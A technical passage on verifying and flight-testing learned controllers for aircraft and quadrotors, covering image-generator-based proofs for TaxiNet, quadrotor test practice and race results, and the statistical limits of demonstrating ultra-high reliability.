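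*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a competition in which four tools attempted 12 closed-loop problems. The networks are small and the starting sets can be narrow. In one problem, a simulated car starts within a 5 cm square and has ten seconds to reach its goal. Another problem involves VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. After a "clear of conflict" message, the pilot may choose any of three accelerations each second, so the analysis has to cover 59,049 possible sequences over ten seconds.

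In all 12 problems, the network receives the vehicle's state directly. If it receives camera images instead, the analysis also needs the set of images that could appear at each state, and no formula gives that set. Researchers have tried several ways to get around this.

### A generative network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a network that generates runway images. They trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images while another is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two latent variables, which represent other changes in the image, such as whether a painted dash is in view. The generator and the taxiing network are then joined into one network with four inputs instead of the 128 pixels of an 8 by 16 image.

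The analysis then had four steps:

1. The researchers divided the states, up to 11 m and 30° either side, into 16,384 cells of about 0.17 m by 0.47°.
2. For each cell, a verification tool found the furthest left and furthest right steering commands that any generated image could cause.
3. The equations of motion gave every cell the aircraft could enter next.
4. To test whether the aircraft stays on the runway (P1), the researchers worked back from the cells beyond the edge. To test whether it moves towards the centre (P2), they worked forward from the starting cells until the reachable set stopped changing.

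The proof of P1 covers any starting position on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably have no room to turn. For P2, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre after 16 seconds. A later study that reran the method got 22 seconds, so the exact time seems to depend on implementation details.

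The analysis allows for the worst generated image at every step, so it covers errors that persist for the whole run, provided the generator can produce the images that cause them. These persistent errors are the dangerous ones for TaxiNet.

That is a large proviso, because the training images all came from the short stretch of runway mentioned earlier. The generator also drew odd-looking images at the extremes of its latent variables, so the researchers narrowed each variable's range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the combinations from the proof. They checked the generator by finding the closest generated image to each training image, and reported that the narrower range made little difference. But this check uses the images the generator was trained on, so it is weak evidence about new ones.

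### Joining the steps together

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, a later study by Cai, Fan and Bak, reduces two sources of overestimation in this method. The first is the lost link between state and command in the heading example. The researchers keep this link by analysing the networks and the equations of motion together, which they call composition. The second is the rounding that occurs when the original method expands the reachable set to whole cells after every step. They round less often by chaining two or three steps into one large network, which they call unrolling.

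On the taxiing problem, the final reachable set contained 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition, and 240 with both composition and two unrolled steps. The proof still depends on the same generator, but a smaller set makes it possible to prove stricter limits.

The improvement mattered more for a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle, where the images had up to 24 times as many values. A car about 60 m from the obstacle and moving at less than 0.3 m/s travels at most 1.5 cm in one control step of 0.05 s. But the analysis tracks only which 0.6 m cell the car may be in, not its position within the cell. Because the car could be at the edge, the analysis has to include the next cell at every step. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the analysis can't rule out a collision, although the car has moved at most 1.5 m.

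Cai and colleagues could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe when they analysed one step at a time. Unrolling three steps let them prove 2,669 safe. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 of the others, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

Running the controller less often also helped, because the car then moves further between roundings. When the researchers cut the rate from 20 to 5 decisions a second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, while the number of cells with simulated crashes rose by 4.4%. This gives developers an incentive to run the controller less often, which made it easier to prove safe but slightly worse at braking.

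### Camera geometry for landing

If a scene is simple enough, engineers can model the camera mathematically. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, did this for an aircraft landing on a runway that appears as two white edge lines on a black background. Geometry gives the position of each line in the image, and a pixel is white if a line crosses it. They wrote this test as a ReLU network with weights calculated by hand, then joined it to the landing controller so that ordinary verification tools could analyse the two together.

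The camera model is exact for this idealised scene and needs no training images, but it requires a lot of computation. Even a 16 by 16 image takes about 17,400 ReLUs for each edge line. The researchers divided the possible views into 4,096 regions. Checking one took 76 seconds on average, so checking all in sequence would take about three and a half days.

The controller reportedly met its requirement, which was modest: the aircraft had to avoid one particular combination of distance, height and pitch. The analysis covered only 20 steps, or two seconds. The model assumes constant speed, no wind, no image noise and an aircraft already lined up with the runway. It also leaves out the shadows and crossing runways that made TaxiNet fail in simulation.

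### A Markov chain built from error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues used their table of TaxiNet's error rates, described earlier, instead of modelling images. They combined it with simple rules for steering and movement to form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A program then calculates the probability that the aircraft goes more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35° away from it.

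In a short example using the published rates, an aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.27, errors in the estimates make the controller turn it right. The aircraft is now to the right of the centreline and pointing right. With probability 0.037, the controller turns it right again, which counts in the model as exceeding 35°. The probability of both right turns is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

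The model's failure rate is not realistic for the aircraft, because one wrong decision in the model moves the aircraft into the next band across the taxiway, whereas a single bad image barely moves the real one. The model is better suited to comparing designs. For example, the researchers added a check that uses the network's internal values to reject images the network is likely to misread. About 82% of images passed. Position accuracy was 66% on those images, compared with 62% on all images, and heading accuracy was 76%, compared with 70%.

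If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. The model assumes that failures are independent, which puts the probability of ten in a row at 3 in 100 million. A lasting shadow or a dirty lens would affect successive images, so the system would probably give up much more often under those conditions.

The calculation is exact, but the rates it uses are estimates. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to account for this, but could do so only for very short runs within a two-hour limit. They also left out mistakes that never occurred in their data. For instance, none of the 398 images from the far-left band led to an estimate on the right, but the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as about 0.75%, even if the images are independent and representative.

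### Stochastic world models

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues proposed a different kind of image generator, a stochastic world model. Each of its latent variables is a physical quantity, such as a measure of the lighting, so researchers can state which conditions a proof covers. They can't do this for a range of ±0.8 in a GAN, because a GAN's latent variables have no clear meaning. The new generator is also small and uses operations that verification tools can handle.

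The researchers compared generated images with simulated camera images they had kept out of training. For taxiing, the typical pixel error was 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the generator of Katz and colleagues, which is about the same size. They did not go on to verify the taxiing system with the new model. Their proofs are all about the braking car, and one set used the older GAN:

| System | Image generator | Image comparison | Closed-loop verification |
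|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | World model | Yes | None reported |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | Yes | None reported |
| Braking, greyscale | Earlier GAN | Yes | All 10,000 cells decided |
| Braking, colour | World model | Yes | 8,175 of 10,000 cells decided |

The greyscale study clearly advanced the proof method by settling the 3,868 cells that the earlier study left undecided. The researchers first searched each cell for a crash, then tried to prove it safe by working forward from the cell and, if that failed, backward from the collision. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes from 3,464. Most of those crashes were unavoidable, because no controller could stop the car in time from roughly 31% of the starting states, even at its hardest braking of about 7.9 m/s².

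The proofs take a lot of computing for such a simple vehicle. The greyscale problem took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, and the researchers estimate that finishing the colour version would take about 3,600. For colour, they also replaced the original perception network with a simpler one, which was easier to verify but less capable, as was the slower braking controller. In about ten hours, they could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with one of the original size and type, whose distance errors were less than half as large.

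### Does a proof about a stand-in camera count?

Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that researchers check learned models that stand in for the camera only on samples, so there is no guarantee that these models match a real camera. For example, a safety proof for TaxiNet could rely on a generator that never learned to draw runway intersections, and the aircraft could still veer off at one.

Images that look almost the same can also have very different effects. Katz and colleagues measured the distance between two images on a scale where turning one black pixel white counts as 1. In Julian and colleagues' stress tests of the small taxiing network, changing each of the 128 pixels by at most 0.028 was enough to steer the aircraft off the taxiway. That is a distance of at most 0.32 per image on the same scale. A generator can therefore produce something close to every real image and still miss those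 that cause a failure.

Cai and colleagues accept that safety with an image generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, but argue that the method offers more than simulation and testing alone. This seems right, because the proof covers every state in a cell and every sequence of images the generator can produce, which no number of test runs could do. The remaining doubt is about the generator, which engineers can investigate separately.

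Akinwande and colleagues respond to the objection with more faithful images, but they acknowledge that no formal guarantee links their model to the camera and that they used only simulated frames. An average pixel error also hides how accurate the model is on the rare images that matter most.

A stronger reply would be to prove the property for every image within some distance of a generated one, then test how many real images fall inside that margin. If 3,000 independent photographs of real runways all fell inside, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 falls outside. As future work, Katz and colleagues suggest combining the generator with pixel noise, which would be a step in this direction. For their network, the proof would probably fail with a margin of 0.32, because that margin would allow disturbances like those that steered the aircraft off the taxiway.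 Developers would first have to train a network that tolerates such disturbances. They would also need a plan for photographs outside the margin, such as a monitor that detects them and stops the aircraft.

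## Testing on quadrotors

Proofs and simulations apply to a model of the vehicle, so researchers still have to check that the real vehicle behaves like the model. For learned controllers, they usually do this first on a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. Test flights are too few to measure how often rare failures occur, but they are useful for finding problems the model left out, such as a late sensor reading or a loose cable.

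### Why researchers use quadrotors

A quadrotor steers by changing the speeds of its four motors. It tilts to move sideways, and the airframe does not level itself, so a controller has to correct the tilt many times a second. If a 5° tilt goes uncorrected, the drone accelerates sideways at 9.81 × tan 5° ≈ 0.86 m/s² and has moved 1.7 m after two seconds. A serious control fault therefore shows up almost at once, whereas the taxiing aircraft with a constant 2 m error did not pass its limit until the ninth second.

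Quadrotors are also cheap to replace if they break. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) tested one policy on ten quadrotors, and the eight commercial models cost between $49 and $500. A 35 g drone flying at 2 m/s has 0.07 joules of kinetic energy, so a net stops it harmlessly. A 966 g racing drone at 28 m/s has about 380 joules, over 5,000 times as much, and people have to stay well away from it.

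Quadrotor controllers differ in how much of them is learned. In a conventional controller, an outer layer turns a position error into a desired tilt, and inner layers turn that tilt into motor speeds. Some researchers let an algorithm choose two numbers in the outer layer, while others train one network to command the motors directly. Success with the first design is weak evidence that the second will work, because the first design's conventional inner layers may correct many of the learned part's mistakes.

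### A sequence of tests

It makes sense to add one new source of error at a time, so that engineers know where to look when something goes wrong:

1. In simulation, they vary properties such as mass, drag and delay, and discard policies that fly badly.
2. They run the policy on the real flight computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and receives the motor commands. This exposes late commands and memory shortages.
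3. They fly the drone on a tether or inside a net, using motion capture, in which cameras around the room track the drone's position to within millimetres. A tether pulls on the drone, so they repeat the important flights without it.
4. They switch the controller to the drone's own sensors and keep the motion capture running only as a record of the true position.
5. They add wind, payload or damage, first separately and then together.

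The second stage matters because a policy that runs fast enough on a desktop computer may be too slow on a drone's processor. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran sensing, radio and control on a single 168 MHz processor. They left about 30% of the processor's time free, which they consider the minimum for every task to finish on schedule. When a drone is flying at 28 m/s, a position estimate that is 30 ms old is off by about 0.85 m.

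Comparing the third and fourth stages separates control faults from estimation faults, just as replacing TaxiNet's estimates with true values did in simulation. If the drone flies well with motion capture and badly without it, the policy may work when its inputs are accurate. In *On Your Own* (2025), a racing drone beat professional pilots in an arena where researchers could use measured positions to tune it, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without those measurements. The measurements may explain some of the difference, but the opponents also differed.

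### What to record and when to stop

Testers need to record everything the controller received and did, including raw sensor data, estimated and true states, proposed and applied commands, any intervention by a safety filter, and the time of each. They should also record the software version, the network's weights, the battery and any repairs. Engineers can then replay the log of a crash through a corrected program without risking another drone.

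They should set the stopping rules before the first flight. For a small drone in a netted room, these might be:

| Measurement | Stop the flight if | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between estimated and true position | It exceeds 0.2 m for 0.1 s | State estimation |
| Age of the newest state estimate | It exceeds 20 ms | Timing |
| Distance to the net | It is less than the stopping distance plus 0.5 m | Control |
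| Any sensor reading | It stays at the sensor's maximum | Saturation |
| Battery voltage | It falls below the maker's limit | Power |

The thresholds are illustrative, but the computer has to enforce the third rule. At 5 m/s, with braking at 4 m/s², an automatic stop that reacts in 0.1 s needs 3.6 m. A pilot who takes half a second to react needs 5.6 m, which is more than some netted rooms allow. Cutting the motors is quicker, but a drone that falls from 3 m lands at nearly 8 m/s.

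An unexplained crash should stop the whole series of test flights, and the drone needs checking before it flies again. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, found that the flexible camera mount on their racing drone regularly shifted after impacts and repairs. A 2° error in the camera's angle shifts the drone's estimate of the position of a gate 10 m away by 0.35 m, and the gates were only 1.5 m wide. After each crash or repair, the team flew one of its more cautious policies round the track, then used the recorded images to correct the angle by comparing where the gates appeared with where they should have been.

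### An untrained controller that did not hit the floor

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac et al., 2017) describes the clearest flight test of a runtime backup, which is also one of the oldest. A learning algorithm controlled a quadrotor's height while conventional software kept it level and in place. A safety controller took over before the quadrotor could hit the floor or the ceiling, which was 2.8 m above the floor.

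The researchers modelled the drone's vertical acceleration as thrust minus gravity plus a disturbance d, which stands for everything the model leaves out. They assumed d was never more than 1.5 m/s² in either direction, then calculated the heights and speeds from which the drone could still be saved. In the first flight, the learning algorithm started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so it commanded no thrust and the drone fell. The safety controller applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. For the next few seconds, control passed back and forth between the learning algorithm and the safety controller near the limit of those heights and speeds, which slowed the learning. After about 60 seconds, the drone was roughly following its target heights and had not hit anything.

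This protection depends on the assumed limit on d. Suppose full thrust gives a net upward acceleration of 5 m/s² and the drone is falling at 2 m/s. It then needs this much height to stop:

No disturbance: 2² / (2 × 5) = 0.40 m

1.5 m/s² downwards: 2² / (2 × 3.5) = 0.57 m

3 m/s² downwards: 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.00 m

If the safety controller waits until 0.57 m and the true disturbance is 3 m/s², the drone reaches the floor at 1.3 m/s.

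To deal with this problem, the researchers added a check on the model. The drone compares the measured disturbance with the expected range, and the safety controller takes over if the model appears unreliable. They tested the check on a lighter quadrotor by switching on a fan near the floor after about 45 seconds. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it, the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

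In another flight, the drone recalculated the safe set from its own data. The first recalculation used only 10 seconds of data and gave a set that was too large. The same check kept the drone away from the floor until a second recalculation, based on 20 seconds of data, corrected the mistake.

The fan test is persuasive because the only planned difference between conditions was the check, but it seems to consist of one flight in each. The check's guarantee is also local, covering the drone's present state but not its whole future path. The setup was far from a finished product, since motion capture supplied the true position and both controllers ran on a laptop that sent commands by radio. A lost connection would therefore have disabled the backup along with the learning algorithm.

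### Tuning a controller within limits

Berkenkamp and colleagues used learning for a narrower task in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). An algorithm chose two numbers, called gains, that set how strongly a Parrot AR.Drone responded to its position and speed as it moved 1 m sideways. The algorithm chose from a grid of 10,000 combinations, and the researchers deliberately included some that would crash the drone.

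After each flight, a statistical model predicted the score μ for every untested combination, along with an uncertainty σ. The algorithm could try a combination only if

μ − 2σ ≥ minimum acceptable score

If the minimum score is 0, the algorithm can try a combination with a predicted score of 3 and an uncertainty of 1, since 3 − 2 × 1 = 1, but not one with a predicted score of 5 and an uncertainty of 3, since 5 − 2 × 3 = −1. Among the permitted combinations, it picks the most uncertain one that might either beat the best score so far or reveal other safe combinations.

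None of the combinations of gains tested in 30 flight experiments fell below the minimum, and the final controller was much smoother and faster than the first. The researchers did not fly ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which has no such limit, but calculated that it would have begun with gains that make the drone unstable.

"Safe" here meant only scoring above a minimum based on how well the first controller flew. This ruled out flying much worse than before, but set no minimum distance from a wall. The statistical guarantee was also weaker than it looks. If the model is right, a combination of gains exactly on the boundary has a 2.3% chance of scoring too low, so thirty independent trials there would have about an even chance of at least one violation. The true risk was presumably lower, because combinations further inside the boundary are safer. A longer paper, *Bayesian Optimization with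 Safety Constraints* (2016), notes that a constant factor such as 2 roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole series. Before the flights began, the researchers chose the model's assumptions about how quickly scores can change, and a bad choice could make unsafe gains look safe.

Controller gains that were safe may become unsafe after a change to the drone. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) describes a useful test for this. The researchers flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, in a series of figure eights and changed the gains of its attitude controller, which controls its tilt, partway through. Because testers know what changed and when, they can measure how long an algorithm takes to detect the change. The team planned 60 rounds in simulation but fewer on the real drone because of its short battery life, a common reason for small samples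 in this field.

### One policy on ten quadrotors

Most trained policies fit one vehicle. For RAPTOR, Eschmann and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained a single small network to imitate all of them. The network has only 2,084 parameters, but its memory lets it estimate how powerful the motors are from the drone's recent responses.

Researchers flew a single shared policy, without retraining, on ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg. Each drone flew five consecutive loops of a figure eight at each of several speeds. The typical position error ranged from 0.07 to 0.19 m across the drones at 10 seconds a loop, and from 0.17 to 0.29 m at 5.5 seconds a loop. On a Crazyflie, the shared policy's error was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a policy trained specifically for that drone.

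In disturbance tests, one drone flew outdoors in a 7 m/s wind with gusts of 10 m/s. It could follow a path while carrying 600 g of water bottles and hover with 1.2 kg. The researchers struck another drone from below hard enough to tilt it past 90°, and it lost height but recovered. When they replaced up to three of a drone's two-bladed propellers with three-bladed ones, a mismatch that never occurred in training, the drone still followed its path.

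Eschmann and colleagues don't report how many flights or crashes there were in these tests, so the tests show that the policy can recover from such disturbances but not how often it does. The tests also favoured the policy because the researchers, to avoid crashes, didn't push all the drones to their limits and were most cautious with the larger ones.

RAPTOR's weights are frozen, but it has a memory, so its commands, unlike TaxiNet's estimates, also depend on what happened earlier in the flight. Testers therefore have to vary the history as well as the current state. For example, the researchers switched the policy on in mid-air at 4.5 m/s. Training used sequences of 5 seconds, but the real drones often flew until their batteries ran out, with no visible decline in performance.

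### Small drones among obstacles

In the LEARN experiments, six Crazyflies flew among obstacles indoors and outdoors without motion capture. They used only their own distance sensors and exchanged positions and speeds by radio. A single drone passed through a 0.2 m gap, about twice its width. In other tests, four drones swapped places through gaps in a row of obstacles.

The researchers used a control barrier function during training to penalise the policy for unsafe actions, but did not run one as a filter in flight. They explain that a runtime filter needs extra computing power and usually depends on knowing exactly where the obstacles are. The flights therefore tested the trained policy alone, with nothing on board to correct it if it headed for a wall.

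Chiu and colleagues report "near zero" collision rates for the real flights but give no counts. In simulation, on a similar straight course with eight drones, about 2% of the drones hit another drone and 2% hit an obstacle. If six real drones each flew six layouts once, we would expect one or two collisions at those rates, with roughly a one in four chance of none. A report of no collisions would therefore be compatible with either the simulated rates or a much better controller. The numbers of flights and collisions, even if small, would be more useful than "near zero".

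### Races reward speed

Drone races provide the best-known flight results for learned controllers. In 2022, Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level human pilots head to head. Its trained policy set the total thrust and the rate of turn about each axis, as a human pilot does, and a conventional controller ran the motors. According to Bahnam and colleagues, Swift reached about 22 m/s on an indoor track and set the fastest time there. Its developers used motion capture to train a correction for the drone's position estimates.

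At the Abu Dhabi races of April 2025, teams had no motion capture and could use only one forward-facing camera and the drone's inertial sensors. The main event was a two-lap time trial on a 170 m track, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). The Delft team behind MonoRace won the time trial and then a knockout contest against three human champions. Their drone reached 28 m/s, and a small trained network commanded its motors 500 times a second.

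The team trained several policies and named each after its time for two laps, so M17 took about 17 seconds to complete both. M17 won the time trial but crashed in two of its seven flights. The most reliable policy, M23, was about six seconds slower and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights.

A policy that crashes often could still win the time trial, which counted only the fastest run in 15 minutes. A policy that finishes half its attempts has a 97% chance of finishing at least one of five, provided the team can repair or replace the drone. A knockout race can also end with no finisher. The official results list no time for the Delft drone or its human opponent in the final.

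If each M23 flight lasted 23 seconds, the 43 flights add up to about 16 minutes, and five failures in that time is about 18 per flight hour. SORA's assurance level II, which is undemanding, corresponds to roughly one loss of control in 100 hours, so M23's rate would be about 1,800 times too high. The comparison is harsh, since M23 wasn't designed for ordinary service and the researchers attribute most of its failures to development or hardware problems. But hardware failures also count in a safety claim, because a falling drone endangers people on the ground even if the network was working.

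The races also included an event with four drones flying at once. The Delft drone could not detect the others, and it flew into one while trying to lap it.

The table compares the flight evidence. "Not stated" means that the researchers' account gives no total.

| Experiment | Vehicle and task | Flights | Crashes or violations | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues, first flight | Quadrotor learning to control its height | 1 shown | None | Nothing |
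| Fisac and colleagues, fan test | Lighter quadrotor in disturbed air | 1 shown with the check, 1 without | None with the check; repeated ground strikes without it | Same drone without the check |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | AR.Drone tuning two gains | 30 | None below the minimum score | First set of gains |
| Eschmann and colleagues | Ten quadrotors flying figures of eight | Not stated | Not stated | Policy trained for one drone |
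| Chiu and colleagues | Up to six Crazyflies among obstacles | Not stated | "Near zero" | Nothing on real drones |
| Bahnam and colleagues, M17 | Racing drone, two laps | 7 | 2 crashes | Human pilots and other teams |
| Bahnam and colleagues, M23 | Racing drone, two laps | 43 | 5 unsuccessful flights | The team's faster policies |

The fan test was the only one to compare flights with and without a safety component under the same disturbance, and it had one of the smallest samples. The largest sample comes from racing, where the researchers' main goal was to fly faster.

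### The sim-to-real gap, measured in flight

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on the real vehicle. It can be small for one measure and large for another. The Delft team ran 100 simulated flights with each racing policy, varying every property of the drone by up to 30%. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones. The simulated success rate was about 90% for every policy, but M17 crashed in two of its seven real flights.

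M23's real success rate of 88% appears to match the simulated rate well, but this may be partly a coincidence. Simulated flights failed because of changes to the drone's physical properties, while the real drone had faulty hardware and errors in its position estimates, which the simulator did not model properly. A simulator can predict the right number of failures but the wrong causes, and the agreement may then disappear when engineers fix a hardware fault such as a bad cable.

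Both of M17's crashes happened because the drone's accelerometer saturated. The sensor could measure up to 16 g, or 16 times the acceleration of gravity. The motors could produce only about 7 g, but vibration and noise pushed the readings to the limit in sharp turns. The sensor then gave badly wrong values, and the drone lost track of its position. The team corrected this by detecting when the readings disagreed with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone, and using the prediction instead.

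M17 completed two of four flights before the correction and all three afterwards. This alone is weak evidence, because a policy that still crashed half the time would complete three in a row one time in eight. The replayed logs are more convincing. When the researchers ran the corrected program on data from the failed flights, its estimated path led into the gate that the drone had hit.

A second fault came from the camera cable, which bent under high thrust and picked up electrical interference. This corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on each of ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted, because the software rejected gate positions that didn't fit its predictions. It crashed when the camera failed completely, and again on the flight with 75% corruption, after travelling more than 25 m without a usable image. The corrupted images were mostly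 clustered in hard manoeuvres, when the drone most needed usable ones. A simulator that corrupted the same share of images at random would have made the fault look much less serious.

The same manoeuvres also overloaded the accelerometer, so a quadrotor designed to rely on one sensor when the other failed could have lost both at once.

Some of RAPTOR's drones bobbed slowly up and down, and the researchers suspected that speed measurements from the motion capture system were arriving late. They reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the speed signal by 10 to 30 ms. The explanation is plausible because the policy uses changes in speed to estimate the effect of its commands, and a late reading makes a change appear to follow the wrong command.

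Eschmann and colleagues conclude that errors in the drone's modelled physics matter less than people often assume, and that delays in software and state estimation matter more. The racing results also suggest this, since the Delft drone stayed in control on its fastest lap even though its measured forces at times differed from the model by more than 30%. However, both teams had varied the drone's physics widely in training and had modelled sensors and delays less fully. Policies tend to fail in ways that training did not cover, so a team with accurate sensors and a narrow range of simulated masses might well find that physics errors matter more. In the fan test, the main problem was a force missing from the modelled physics.

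Engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality more directly by feeding the commands from a real flight into the simulator and comparing the two paths. If the simulated drone follows the same path but always reacts 20 ms earlier, the simulator is probably missing a delay. If the paths separate only in sharp turns, engineers can examine how the simulator models the sensors and aerodynamics in those turns.

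### What carries over to larger aircraft

The algorithms carry over most easily to other aircraft, because a safe set, a check on the model or a limit on the risk of each trial doesn't depend on having four rotors. Engineers still have to recalculate the numbers for each aircraft. This may be difficult, because a full aircraft model has many more variables than the height and vertical speed that Fisac and colleagues needed.

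Other aircraft can also fail in the same ways as quadrotors. Any aircraft's sensors can reach their limits or suffer interference, and one cause can disable several at once. A developer of a camera-guided taxiing system could learn from the racing drone to test the camera during hard braking and on rough pavement, when vibration is worst.

Timing faults also occur on large aircraft, but it takes a longer delay to cause harm. With a 10° heading error at 5 m/s, a taxiing aircraft moves only 2.6 cm sideways in 30 ms, so a delay that makes a small drone bob up and down would hardly affect the aircraft's steering. A half-second delay would matter much more. Developers should measure delays as is done for quadrotors, but set limits that suit the aircraft.

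Quadrotor dynamics do not apply to aeroplanes. The heaviest of RAPTOR's ten drones weighed 75 times as much as the lightest, but a loaded Cessna 208B weighs over 1,600 times as much as the heaviest. All ten drones could hover, whereas an aeroplane stalls if it flies too slowly. An aeroplane also responds more slowly to its controls, so there is no reason to expect a policy trained to correct a drone hundreds of times a second to suit it.

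The sensing conditions also differ. Motion capture gave several of these controllers nearly perfect position data, which no aircraft has in service. The racing drone flew without motion capture but relied on square gates of known size in known places, whereas the painted lines on a taxiway may be worn, wet or crossed by a runway.

A four-tonne aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s has about 50,000 joules of kinetic energy, 130 times as much as the racing drone at full speed, and it has people on board. Quadrotor researchers can let a policy crash and learn from the log, but developers of larger aircraft have to find most of the same faults earlier in development, or in tests with a pilot ready to take over.

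Failure rates measured on quadrotors don't carry over to aircraft, because they can be too high or too low. The loose camera cable made the racing drone fail more often than a certified aircraft with better wiring would. But an indoor hall has no rain or low sun, and its layout stays the same, so the same software could fail far more often at an airport.

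## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

A developer who has simulated, analysed and flown a controller still has to persuade a regulator that the results justify the safety claim. Even a series of tests without failures gives limited statistical support for that claim, and very little for the rarest failures. Developers therefore need other evidence, which they can set out in an assurance case, a structured argument that a reviewer can check and challenge.

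### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an aircraft completes n flights without a failure. If each flight fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

After 300 flights without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of flights fail. If one flight in the series fails, the developer needs about 474 flights in total to reach the same conclusion.

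The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Demonstrating this would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or a thousand years for a fleet of a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour seems reasonable for one system among the many on board, even though nobody can test for it. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of suffering the failure at least once in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

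### Two arguments from 1993

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. For an assessor with no earlier knowledge of the program, they derived

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running a million. After a short test, an assessor can be strongly confident of a million failure-free hours only if they were almost as confident before the test.

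NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

They also checked whether finding and fixing bugs would reach the target sooner. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first.

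Both papers concern handwritten software, but their arguments depend only on whether the system fails, so they apply equally to a trained network. The test time depends on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could be tested to their target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so it can't be tested this quickly. A backup controller is better suited to this kind of testing because it acts only when the monitor activates it, and testers can trigger takeovers as often as they like.

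### Replies to the 1993 arguments

Littlewood and Strigini found that a team's record of building reliable systems with the same methods gives assessors less confidence in its next system than one might expect. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the estimated chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten, which is more than developers of learned flight controllers can yet show, would still leave an estimated one in twelve chance of failure.

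Redundancy may not solve the problem, because different versions of a program can fail together. For example, a system might run three versions once a second and fail only if at least two fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the possible rate as high as 10⁻², a million times higher. They describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

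Versions of a controller fail together partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Two taxiing networks trained by different teams could both follow a misleading shadow. Testing may not expose this. If the versions fail together once in 10 million hours on average, a century of continuous testing has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

A third reply treats the backup differently from the learned controller. A short program may contain no design faults at all, and an assessor can estimate the probability of that. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how this leads to simple arithmetic:

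P(both fail) ≤ P(learned controller fails) × P(backup contains a fault)

If the learned controller needs help on one flight in 100, and the chance that the backup contains a design fault is one in 1,000, the two together fail on at most one flight in 100,000. Snow can't introduce a design fault into a faultless backup, although it can make a faulty one fail more often, so the independence problem largely disappears. The figure of one in 1,000 still needs to be justified, and a backup counts as faultless only if its assumptions about braking on snow are correct. Worn brakes and other physical failures need a separate allowance.

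This argument doesn't work for the perception network, which everybody knows to be imperfect.

Designers can also avoid needing such low failure rates from software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry in the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so other protection had to provide the rest of the required reliability. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* similarly recommends designing systems so that their reliability doesn't depend on quantities nobody can measure. A less critical function also has a less demanding target. A large airline completes the 300,000 failure-free flights needed to show that a major taxiing failure is rare enough in a few months, although no test programme does.

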